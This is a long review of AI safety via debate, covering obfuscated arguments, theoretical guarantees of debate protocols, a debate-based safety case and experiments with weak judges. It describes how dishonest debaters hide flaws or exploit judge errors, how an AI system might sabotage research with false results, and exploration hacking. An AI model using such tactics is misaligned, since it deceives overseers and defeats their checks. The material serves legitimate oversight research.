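Factoring is also an extreme case because a partial search reveals almost nothing. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant distinguishes it from a weaker kind of obfuscation, common in tasks such as finding the best option. In those tasks, a debater gives the best answer found so far, and more work might reveal a better one. A designer could test for this weaker kind by giving one side more compute and seeing whether the verdict changes.

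### Why an honest argument can look the same

The physics debates provided the less artificial examples. Barnes and Christiano drew argument trees for wrong answers to three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the trees except to look at every question in it. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

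A judge cannot simply reject all such arguments, because honest ones can be just as unwieldy. One honest tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. Another had more than 20 nodes with only one branch finished. In that second tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular node, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it.

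The debaters' stated probabilities did not help much either. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. This high threshold comes from the logarithmic scoring rule. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest debater says 96%, a judge must be about 98.9% sure of the claim for the honest answer to get the better expected score.

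Small differences of this kind determine whether a long argument holds. The next table assumes that one faulty step defeats the whole argument and that faults are independent.

| Chance that each step is sound | Chance that 30 steps are all sound | Chance that 60 steps are all sound |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 96% | 29% | 9% |

A dishonest debater attacking a true conclusion can therefore concede that every step is 96% likely to be sound and still claim that the whole argument probably fails. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to make much the same claim. In both debates, one side says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. Any step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

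Barnes and Christiano considered two other possible warning signs, but honest arguments can show both. An obfuscated argument does not match the reasoning that led the debater to a belief. An honest argument may not match it either, because the debater has to replace intuitions and shortcuts with something a judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments also tend to be long and to depend on every step.

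When neither debater can find a flaw in an argument, the judge risks either accepting a flawed argument or rejecting a sound one. Calling a draw does not solve the problem either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from AISI, describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

### How far the evidence goes

Barnes and Christiano wrote that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments, and that they seemed able to do so themselves for every physics question they had been studying. They did not report how many arguments they built, how long anyone searched for the flaws, or how often judges accepted the false conclusions. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of arguments and "eyeballed" them, and that they had not established the problem in a way that should necessarily convince others.

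A reader of the December 2020 update asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A fresh expert might have found some quickly, and physics puzzles might be unusually easy to obfuscate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is therefore a likely result of debate in some settings. The physics debates only weakly support that conclusion. People looking for winning strategies found obfuscation, but no AI system had learned it through training, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did not find it to be a problem in practice. Human experiments may also underestimate the danger, because AI systems might be better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments, as the reply to the reader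 noted.

### How much can debaters with limited computation support?

The original theory of debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. Such debaters could always find the one false leaf, however large the tree, so a judge could trust the whole argument after following a single path through it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems could do something similar with far less computation, by using their own compact representations of a problem to find the right path.

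They concluded that this hope was too optimistic. If an honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, can describe the difference. Debate with cross-examination can in theory settle questions whose supporting arguments are exponentially long, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to computations of practical length, debate can settle only questions in a class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes down a proof of manageable length, and Arthur, who has ordinary computing power and may make random choices, checks it.

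*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses what this means for a two-level debate. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 large steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation then takes a million small steps. If the opponent knows which large step is wrong, the debaters can write out the 1,000 large steps and explain only that one, for about 2,000 steps in total. If nobody knows which one is wrong, they have to explain them all, which takes about a million steps.

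Some large arguments are still safe to trust. One kind can be wrong only if it contains many flaws. If a false conclusion required faults in at least 1% of a million steps, a random check of 300 steps would find one about 95% of the time. If a single fault were enough, the check would have to cover 950,000 steps to have the same chance of finding it. Another kind is short enough for the debaters to search completely. Barnes and Christiano measure "short" against the computation used in training, which can be enormous, so debate might still verify arguments far too large for a person to check unaided.

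But they doubted that this would cover many important decisions. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience. If a dishonest argument is built from different concepts, the expert's understanding may not help them find the flaw.

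### Arguing that the argument is suspicious

One commenter proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but warned that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist might feel that an approach makes a problem messy because similar approaches have done so before. That feeling gives the judge no step to check, and the dishonest debater can claim to be just as experienced and to feel the opposite.

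Whether a judge can tell that an argument looks odd depends on the subject. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious if someone analysed forces where an argument about energy would usually be simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

Obfuscation may also be harder than the examples suggest. According to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but in other subjects it may be difficult in ways the honest debater can demonstrate, and a large set of false claims may soon contradict itself.

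The post explores a way to test whether the opponent can answer the kind of question the argument relies on. In the factoring case, the honest debater multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about factors of the result. If the copy claims to know that a range contains no factor when the range does contain one, the honest debater can prove that the copy is lying. The test works only if the honest debater can create problems with known answers and the opponent cannot tell them from real ones. The post gives an example from cryptography where creating such problems is too hard.

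A commenter also asked what would happen if the copy answered "I don't know". According to the reply, this would count against the opponent only if the test problem was about as difficult as the disputed one, and the researchers did not know a useful way to define similar difficulty.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another suggestion was to have both debaters write out complete arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote any passage that seemed unsupported, and the other would have to point to the sentences that support it.

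According to the reply, this does work and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it limits debate to arguments the debaters can write out in full, which is the limit the researchers had hoped to escape. It also gives up much of the benefit of recursion. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computation to go through every step, the debaters could submit full proofs to an AI checker trained to imitate a person, without complicated debate rules.

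### Relying on what a model has learned from data

Barnes and Christiano turned to a different approach for knowledge that comes from experience. Suppose one debater says that energy arguments have worked better than force arguments on past physics problems, and the other says the reverse. They could in principle keep splitting the past problems in half, disputing one half each time, until they reached a single case. But an AI system is unlikely to remember how well each method worked on each training example, so neither debater would know which half to dispute.

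*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains Christiano's proposal to go through the data once and produce something people can consult afterwards. In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photos happens to stand on snow. An ordinary image classifier might learn to identify huskies by the snow, and then misclassify a husky on grass.

The proposed method instead searches for written instructions that people find plausible in advance and that lead people who follow them to label the known photos correctly. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photos as well as "a husky is a picture with many white pixels", but people find the first far more plausible. People then use the selected instructions to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Similarly, instructions learned from many physics problems could help a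 judge decide whether to expect an energy argument or a force argument to work, without relying on either debater's assurance.

The post describes the method as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching through long texts for the best instructions is difficult, and nobody knows whether words can efficiently convey everything a neural network learns, such as how proteins fold. The instructions could also become so long that people would need debate or a similar method to use them. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

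Brown-Cohen and colleagues later revised the rules of debate. In their prover-estimator protocol, the opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

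## Which debate protocols come with guarantees on a limited budget?

A guarantee for debate is a theorem that, under certain rules, the honest side does better than the dishonest side no matter how the dishonest side plays. The proof uses mathematical models of the judge and debaters, so the theorem applies to real debates only as far as the models resemble real judges and debaters.

### The original theorem

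Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists usually consider such algorithms practical. With exponential growth, each added symbol multiplies the running time.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI system may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can settle a class called NP, which includes puzzles like Sudoku. If a second system may reply, Alice wins when she can make a statement x such that the judge H rules for her whatever reply y Bob gives. In symbols, for a question q:

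∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. The theorem is that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by both debaters leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

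Counting the primes in a range is one such problem. Debaters can settle the count by halving the range each turn, but the honest debater must know how many primes each half contains. For a range up to a number with 200 binary digits, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. At a billion billion steps per second, a computer would take about 40,000 years.

This guarantee is weak because it limits the judge's work but not the debaters', so the winning honest strategy may be one that no real system could carry out. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only".

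### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computation too, but still lets the dishonest debater compute without limit.

In this model, the task is a plan with T steps, some of which need human judgment. In one example, a researcher wants to review the literature on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The statistics are mechanical, but someone has to decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. The debaters predict what a person would decide, and only the judge asks real people.

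The basic protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out every step of the plan, including the human answers she predicts.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, or accepts the whole transcript.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

An honest Bob can find a mistake by carrying out the plan himself and comparing. A dishonest Bob facing a correct transcript has nothing to point to. The theorem gives these costs, leaving out constant factors:

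| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | T × log T |
| Judge's computation | l × log T, where l is the length of one question to a person |
| Questions to people | A fixed number, however large T is |

These figures require cross-examination, with separate copies of each debater and a judge who reads only selected parts of the transcript. Without cross-examination, the debaters find the disputed step by repeated halving, and Alice has to write down the full state of the work at each midpoint. The judge's work then also grows with the amount of memory the plan uses.

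The theorem also covers tasks where Alice has to find the solution herself, provided that people could check her argument for it step by step. The main restriction is that someone must be able to write the whole argument in a form people can judge, and the debaters must be good at predicting those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in a later paper that, for a software project, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that shortening the transcript by recursion brings back obfuscated arguments.

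People also disagree with each other, so a second version of the protocol lets human answers vary at random. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. If she says three-quarters of people would call a study flawed and Bob objects, the judge asks many people and rules for Alice if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

This version works only if small shifts in human answers do not change the plan's result much. This sensitivity is measured by a number K. If no answer's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final result can shift by at most K times that amount. Suppose a plan asks for 1,000 judgments. If a single "no" makes the plan fail, K can be as high as 1,000. If the plan follows the majority and each answer has a two-thirds chance of being yes, K is only about 5.

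The number of questions people must answer grows with K², so for the first plan it would far exceed the 1,000 needed to check everything directly. Even at K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question (assuming its logarithm is natural), because it compares Alice's probability with the real share to within a sixth of a percentage point. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and the team's computer-checked version uses different ones, but a fixed number of questions can still be far too many.

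### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep recursion without requiring Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, builds the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates how likely the claim in question is to be true, and Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her answer.
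2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims, which also shows how he thinks they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the current claim holds. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction.
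5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on that one from step 2.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judge rules on a single leaf. Alice gains or loses according to whether Bob's estimate missed the ruling in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so the judge's ruling counts most.

### A flaw hidden among sixteen leaves

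Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with four subclaims, each with four leaves. The root claim depends on all sixteen leaves, and exactly one is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and Alice would win 15 times out of 16.

Under the new rules, Bob can simply report what he knows:

```
ROOT CLAIM         Bob's estimate: 0%
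 |
 |-- 4 SUBCLAIMS   75% each (exactly one is false)
      |
      |-- 4 LEAVES under each subclaim   93.75% each (15 in 16)
```

These estimates agree with one another, so Alice gains nothing on average from the random draws. At a leaf, she can bet that 93.75% is too low. She then gains 1/16 of a point in the 15 of 16 debates where the leaf is true and loses 15/16 in the one where it is false, which averages to zero. Betting that 93.75% is too high does no better.

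Now suppose the root claim is true, Alice knows that all sixteen leaves are true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. The judge always finds the leaf true, so Alice gains 1/16 of a point in every debate. Bob would lose less by admitting at the start that the claim is true, because Alice would then earn only the opening reward, 1/64 of a point in this tree.

| | False claim, one false leaf | True claim, no false leaf |
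|---|---|---|
| Alice's wins if Bob has to find a flaw | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Alice's average points if Bob says 0% | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Alice's average points if Bob estimates correctly | 0 | 0.0156 |

In the last two rows, only the sound argument pays.

The example depends on Alice knowing no more than Bob. If she knew which leaf was false, she could avoid it and gain 1/16 of a point every time, four times what a true claim earns against an honest Bob. The proof therefore assumes that Bob has somewhat more computation than Alice and can consult copies of her, so if she can tell which leaf is false, he can use the same ability to correct his estimates.

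### The theorem and its stability assumption

The theorem has one part for each side. In both parts, d is the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ (rho) is the tree's sensitivity to errors in the estimates.

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her tree is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average down to

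(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who lies on one question in five therefore earns at most 80% of the honest reward, plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if training brings Alice to her best strategy against a Bob who has adapted to her, she will answer almost all questions correctly. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up.

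Stability means that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim above them. If the estimate for each subclaim is off by at most one percentage point, the estimate for the claim can be off by at most ρ points. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. But if a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims. Ought's weakest-link rule made every claim in its trees depend on all its subclaims in this way.

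An unstable tree reduces the reward for honesty. With nine subclaims per claim and three levels of splitting, the reward is 1/81 of a point if ρ = 3, but 1/6,561 if every subclaim is essential. Training needs more debates to distinguish a smaller reward from chance.

If the tree is less stable than the rules assume, an honest Alice can lose despite knowing the right answer, because Bob can make a true claim look false by slightly understating the probability of each subclaim. The guarantee against dishonest claims does not need stability, so instability leads to more false negatives but not more false positives. Alice needs only one stable way to argue her case, but for some claims she may not be able to find one. Mathematical proofs are a likely example, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give such proofs to a proof-checking program and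 debate only claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The guarantee on Bob's computation is also weak, because the theorem's upper limit grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim. For the sixteen-leaf tree, with η set to a tenth of the honest reward, the formula gives about 27 billion times the length of the question, before constant factors. Checking all sixteen leaves would take much less computation. A real Bob might need far less than the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that. The proof also builds Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find him.

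An earlier preprint contained an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They represent the disputed computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output is wrong.

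The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the gate's output and its two inputs. A pointer to one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the total is log₂ s + 3:

| Gates in the computation | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 13 |
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |

The judge uses all but three of these bits only to find where to look. The paper's main result is that, for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This follows from applying the same trick to the judge's own work in an ordinary debate. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which adds a limited amount of advice that may depend on the question's length but not on its content.) No protocol can do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n of them, and choosing at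 random what to read saves at most three bits.

The researchers' theorems show that a million-bit question needs a minimum of roughly 20 queries, and that the upper limit rises with the size of the computation, to 43 queries for a trillion gates. The theorems don't support the researchers' conclusion that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem.

Bob's pointer would fit easily into Ought's 200-character limit, and it is enough because anyone who looks at a faulty gate can see the fault. In Ought's argument about the film banned in China, pointing to the faulty step would not have told the judge what was missing. The result is also stated in bits rather than human judgments, and it assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. It is still an open problem whether debaters with limited computation could keep the judge's reading so short, and how much work questions about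 human values would add.

### Checking one system without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. They offer protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge that it carried out a plan correctly.

In one of these protocols, the system first sends a short digital fingerprint of its list of predicted human answers, so that it can't change the list later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that running the plan with those answers leads to the result it claims. The judge then compares a random sample of the answers with what people actually say.

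The random check works only if the plan is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. If the plan tolerates errors in up to 1% of the answers and the judge checks 200 answers at random, a system with more than 1% wrong answers has at most about a 13% chance of escaping detection. Checking 600 answers lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

Like stability, robustness rules out arguments that one flaw can ruin. A contract with 1,000 clauses, any of which could be disastrous, does not qualify. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if 20 people judged each clause, 11 wrong answers out of 20,000 could still hide a disastrous clause. Some restriction like this is unavoidable, because earlier work proved that no single-system protocol can efficiently check every task that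 relies on outside judgments.

Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice. They also assume that the judge has a full description of the plan, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

The results differ in how far they allow for random errors and for systematic ones, which a debater can seek out.

| Result | Allows random errors? | Allows errors a debater can seek out? |
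|---|---|---|
| Original PSPACE theorem | No | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate, basic version | No | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate with varying answers | Yes, if the plan is not too sensitive | No |
| Prover-estimator debate | No | No |
| Bits the judge must read | No | No |
| Single system with a robust plan | A small share | The same small share, if the AI system can't choose the plan |

In the original theorem, a single mistaken belief can reverse a verdict. Suppose a judge is right about every number from 1 to 20 except 15, which the judge believes is prime. Alice can claim that the range contains nine primes, falsely counting 15 as one of them. Bob correctly leads the debate to 15, but the judge rules against him. This can happen even though the judge is right about 95% of the numbers, because the debaters choose which one the judge sees.

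The version of doubly-efficient debate in which people's answers vary allows for disagreement, but not for a majority that is wrong. If 80% of people would overlook a flaw in a study and approve it, the theorem treats 80% as the correct probability of approval, and Alice can rely on the study without breaking any rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how to handle judges who answer some questions incorrectly as an open problem.

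Prover-estimator debate treats the judge's ruling as the truth. In the sixteen-leaf example, suppose the judge approves the false leaf 40% of the time. If Bob keeps his estimates, Alice averages 0.025 points for the false claim, more than the 0.0156 she would earn for a true claim against an honest Bob. Bob can protect himself by predicting the judge's mistakes, but then he has to rate the false claim at 40%, and Alice still earns 40% of the reward for a true one. If she finds a kind of false leaf that the judge always approves, she earns the same reward as for a true claim.

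A robust plan offers some protection even against shared mistakes. A plan that tolerates wrong answers to 2% of its questions still gives the right result if people get 1% wrong and the AI system gets another 1% wrong, wherever the errors fall. The protection weakens if the system can propose its own plan, since it could pick one with many questions that people get wrong.

How easily debaters can find such mistakes in people is an empirical question. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage in debates where the researchers know the correct answer.

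### What a safety case still has to assume about people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The company would train the system with prover-estimator debate until it is honest in all but a small share of cases, and would use it only where a few errors cannot do serious harm.

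The sketch lists "good human input" among its key assumptions, meaning that human answers, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that reach a judge. To make this more plausible, the sketch excludes questions about values and keeps to technical matters, where its authors expect people to be less systematically biased.

To establish this assumption, the developer would have to measure judges' errors on leaves chosen by a debater trained to win. Testing judges on a random sample of questions would not be enough, because Alice decides which claims reach them.

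Using a model in place of people during training adds the risk that Alice will find claims that the model approves but people would reject. The developer therefore also has to compare the model's judgments with people's on the claims that a trained Alice chooses.

Bob also has to try to win. The sketch warns of exploration hacking, where a system avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, Bob might withhold a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. The sketch calls for evidence that neither debater is giving up much reward in this way, but leaves open how to obtain it robustly.

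They also propose to keep training the system while it is in use, with every answer open to debate, so that it stays honest. That would not correct a mistake the judges always make, since the same kind of judge would keep rewarding it. The authors do not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety this way, but they hope better techniques will change that.

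## Do larger budgets and stronger debaters reduce wrong verdicts in experiments?

Adding a critic often makes a weak judge more accurate. Extra turns help less consistently, and there is little evidence that longer rebuttals make judges accept fewer false claims. Most experiments vary the number of turns or the skill of the debaters but keep the length of each statement fixed, so they can't show how often a judge accepts a false claim only because the rebuttal was too short.

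### Experiments before 2025

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long reading passages. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither the one-turn nor the two-turn debates significantly improved human judges' accuracy. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. The judges in that study could not read the passage and relied on what the debaters said and quoted. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, perhaps because a debater who has the passage can usually find the sentence that disproves a false claim.

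Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped judges who could not read the passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which one AI system argues for its answer without an opponent.

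This pattern roughly matches Ought's two failures. Debate helped more when judges had not read the passage and lacked facts that a quote could supply than when they could see the whole problem but reasoned about it incorrectly. The match is only rough because the experiments also differed in their models and rules.

Most of these debaters had no training in debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training the debaters made a judge more accurate. The questions had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

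### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which nothing was hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

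The researchers scored judges on recognizing correct solutions and on recognizing wrong ones, then averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The last column below compares debate with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
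| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic.

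In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions after either one. This is the most direct evidence that debate reduces false positives.

Results were less uniform in a second comparison, where some judges saw only the solution and others also saw the critic's opening statement. With the statement, the share of wrong solutions accepted fell by 35.0 percentage points for the Qwen judge and 20.5 points for the Gemini judge, but rose by 8.5 points for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's score still improved because it also accepted more of the correct solutions, many of which it had rejected without the critic. That share rose by 33.3 points.

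Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. They reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges that benefited from debate had done so in 91% to 100% of the sampled debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and it is not clear that a longer critique would have changed this.

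Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (rewritten in June 2026), instead describes a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps. The threshold can't simply be the share of problems a judge can solve alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and did not.

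Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's opinion, so many of the remaining errors were probably the critic's. Most of those were wrong solutions that the critic had approved. A longer rebuttal or a simpler step would not fix them, because the critic had not noticed the flaw.

The researchers also replaced the Qwen judge with the larger model that had written the debates:

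| What the judge saw | Score with the smaller judge | Score with the larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Solution and the critic's opening statement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Full debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The larger judge did much better than the smaller one when neither had a critic, but hardly any better when both did. On these problems, a good critic could substitute for a better judge.

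### Do extra turns help?

Later turns also added nothing measurable (last two rows of the table). In all three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Each speech had a fixed length limit, so the test varied the number of turns but not how long each could be.

Elasky and colleagues looked at debates in which the Qwen judge accepted a solution after the opening statements but rejected it after the full exchange, although both debaters considered it correct. The judge had often invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while working through it. Since the debaters had nothing left to rebut, these wrong verdicts came from the judge's reasoning.

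Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn helped only a weakened judge. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition mathematics and used a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the shorter version, one copy of the trained model wrote a solution and another criticized it. The longer version added a reply from the solver. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had no benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

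With the weakened judge, training with the longer debate produced the best verdicts and the highest solver accuracy, followed by the shorter debate and then training without a critic. Training with the longer debate and the weakened judge made the solver almost as accurate as training with the shorter debate and the normal judge. The extra turn may have helped by giving the debaters more room or by exposing false claims in the critique, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

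An informal study by the group Arcadia Alignment found that the effect of an extra turn depends on the task. The group imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers picked the solutions that did best in these exchanges, since training would reward those, and checked how many were correct.

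The study covered 28 questions. On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest without any critique lowered accuracy, so the ratings tended to favor incorrect solutions. With a critique, picking this way raised accuracy instead, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. A rebuttal also helped on grid puzzles. But on mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean, a rebuttal lowered accuracy while making the solver more successful at convincing the judge. The extra turn apparently helped the solver defend faulty proofs.

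Arcadia Alignment also tested stronger opponents by selecting the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals, but accuracy barely changed. The group suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or the selection too mild, to show the benefit. Kenton and colleagues report that training the critic did matter in some of their preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic at all. Full training puts much more pressure on a judge than choosing among 50 solutions does, which may explain the difference.

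### Longer critiques and shorter steps

Kenton and colleagues varied the length limit on critiques mainly to keep the game balanced. Under their loosest limit, 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable. In a post about the paper, they add that the solver's accuracy collapsed without a limit. The critic's hidden reasoning was never limited, so the critic could look for flaws at length even when it had little room to explain them.

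In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic on two tasks. The critic learned to tell accurately whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The model could evidently learn to recognize errors, so the main obstacle seems to have been getting the judge to accept what it said. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or its feedback too noisy, but they had not ruled out that a critic with more room would have learned faster.

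More text from one side does not always make up for the lack of an opponent. Elasky and colleagues gave some judges two consultants, each defending its own answer. The larger Qwen judge's score did not improve significantly, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points. Arcadia Alignment gave the solver as much extra room to think as a critique and rebuttal would have used. Debate did better on programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on Lean proofs.

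One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows two critiques of similar length with opposite effects. A program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. It used a formula that the critic suspected was wrong. The critic tested it on a centre point with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6 steps:

| | Critic's answer for the small case | Judge's belief that the program is correct |
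|---|---|---|
| Weaker critique | 6, the same as the formula | 59% |
| Stronger critique | 4, so the formula fails | 0% |

Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but the critique's arithmetic is also wrong. The walk reaches the first neighbour in one step and then takes four more on average to reach the other, so the correct answer is 5. The formula does fail, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it did so by accepting a faulty calculation. A critic could presumably have used a similar miscalculation to persuade it that a correct program was wrong.

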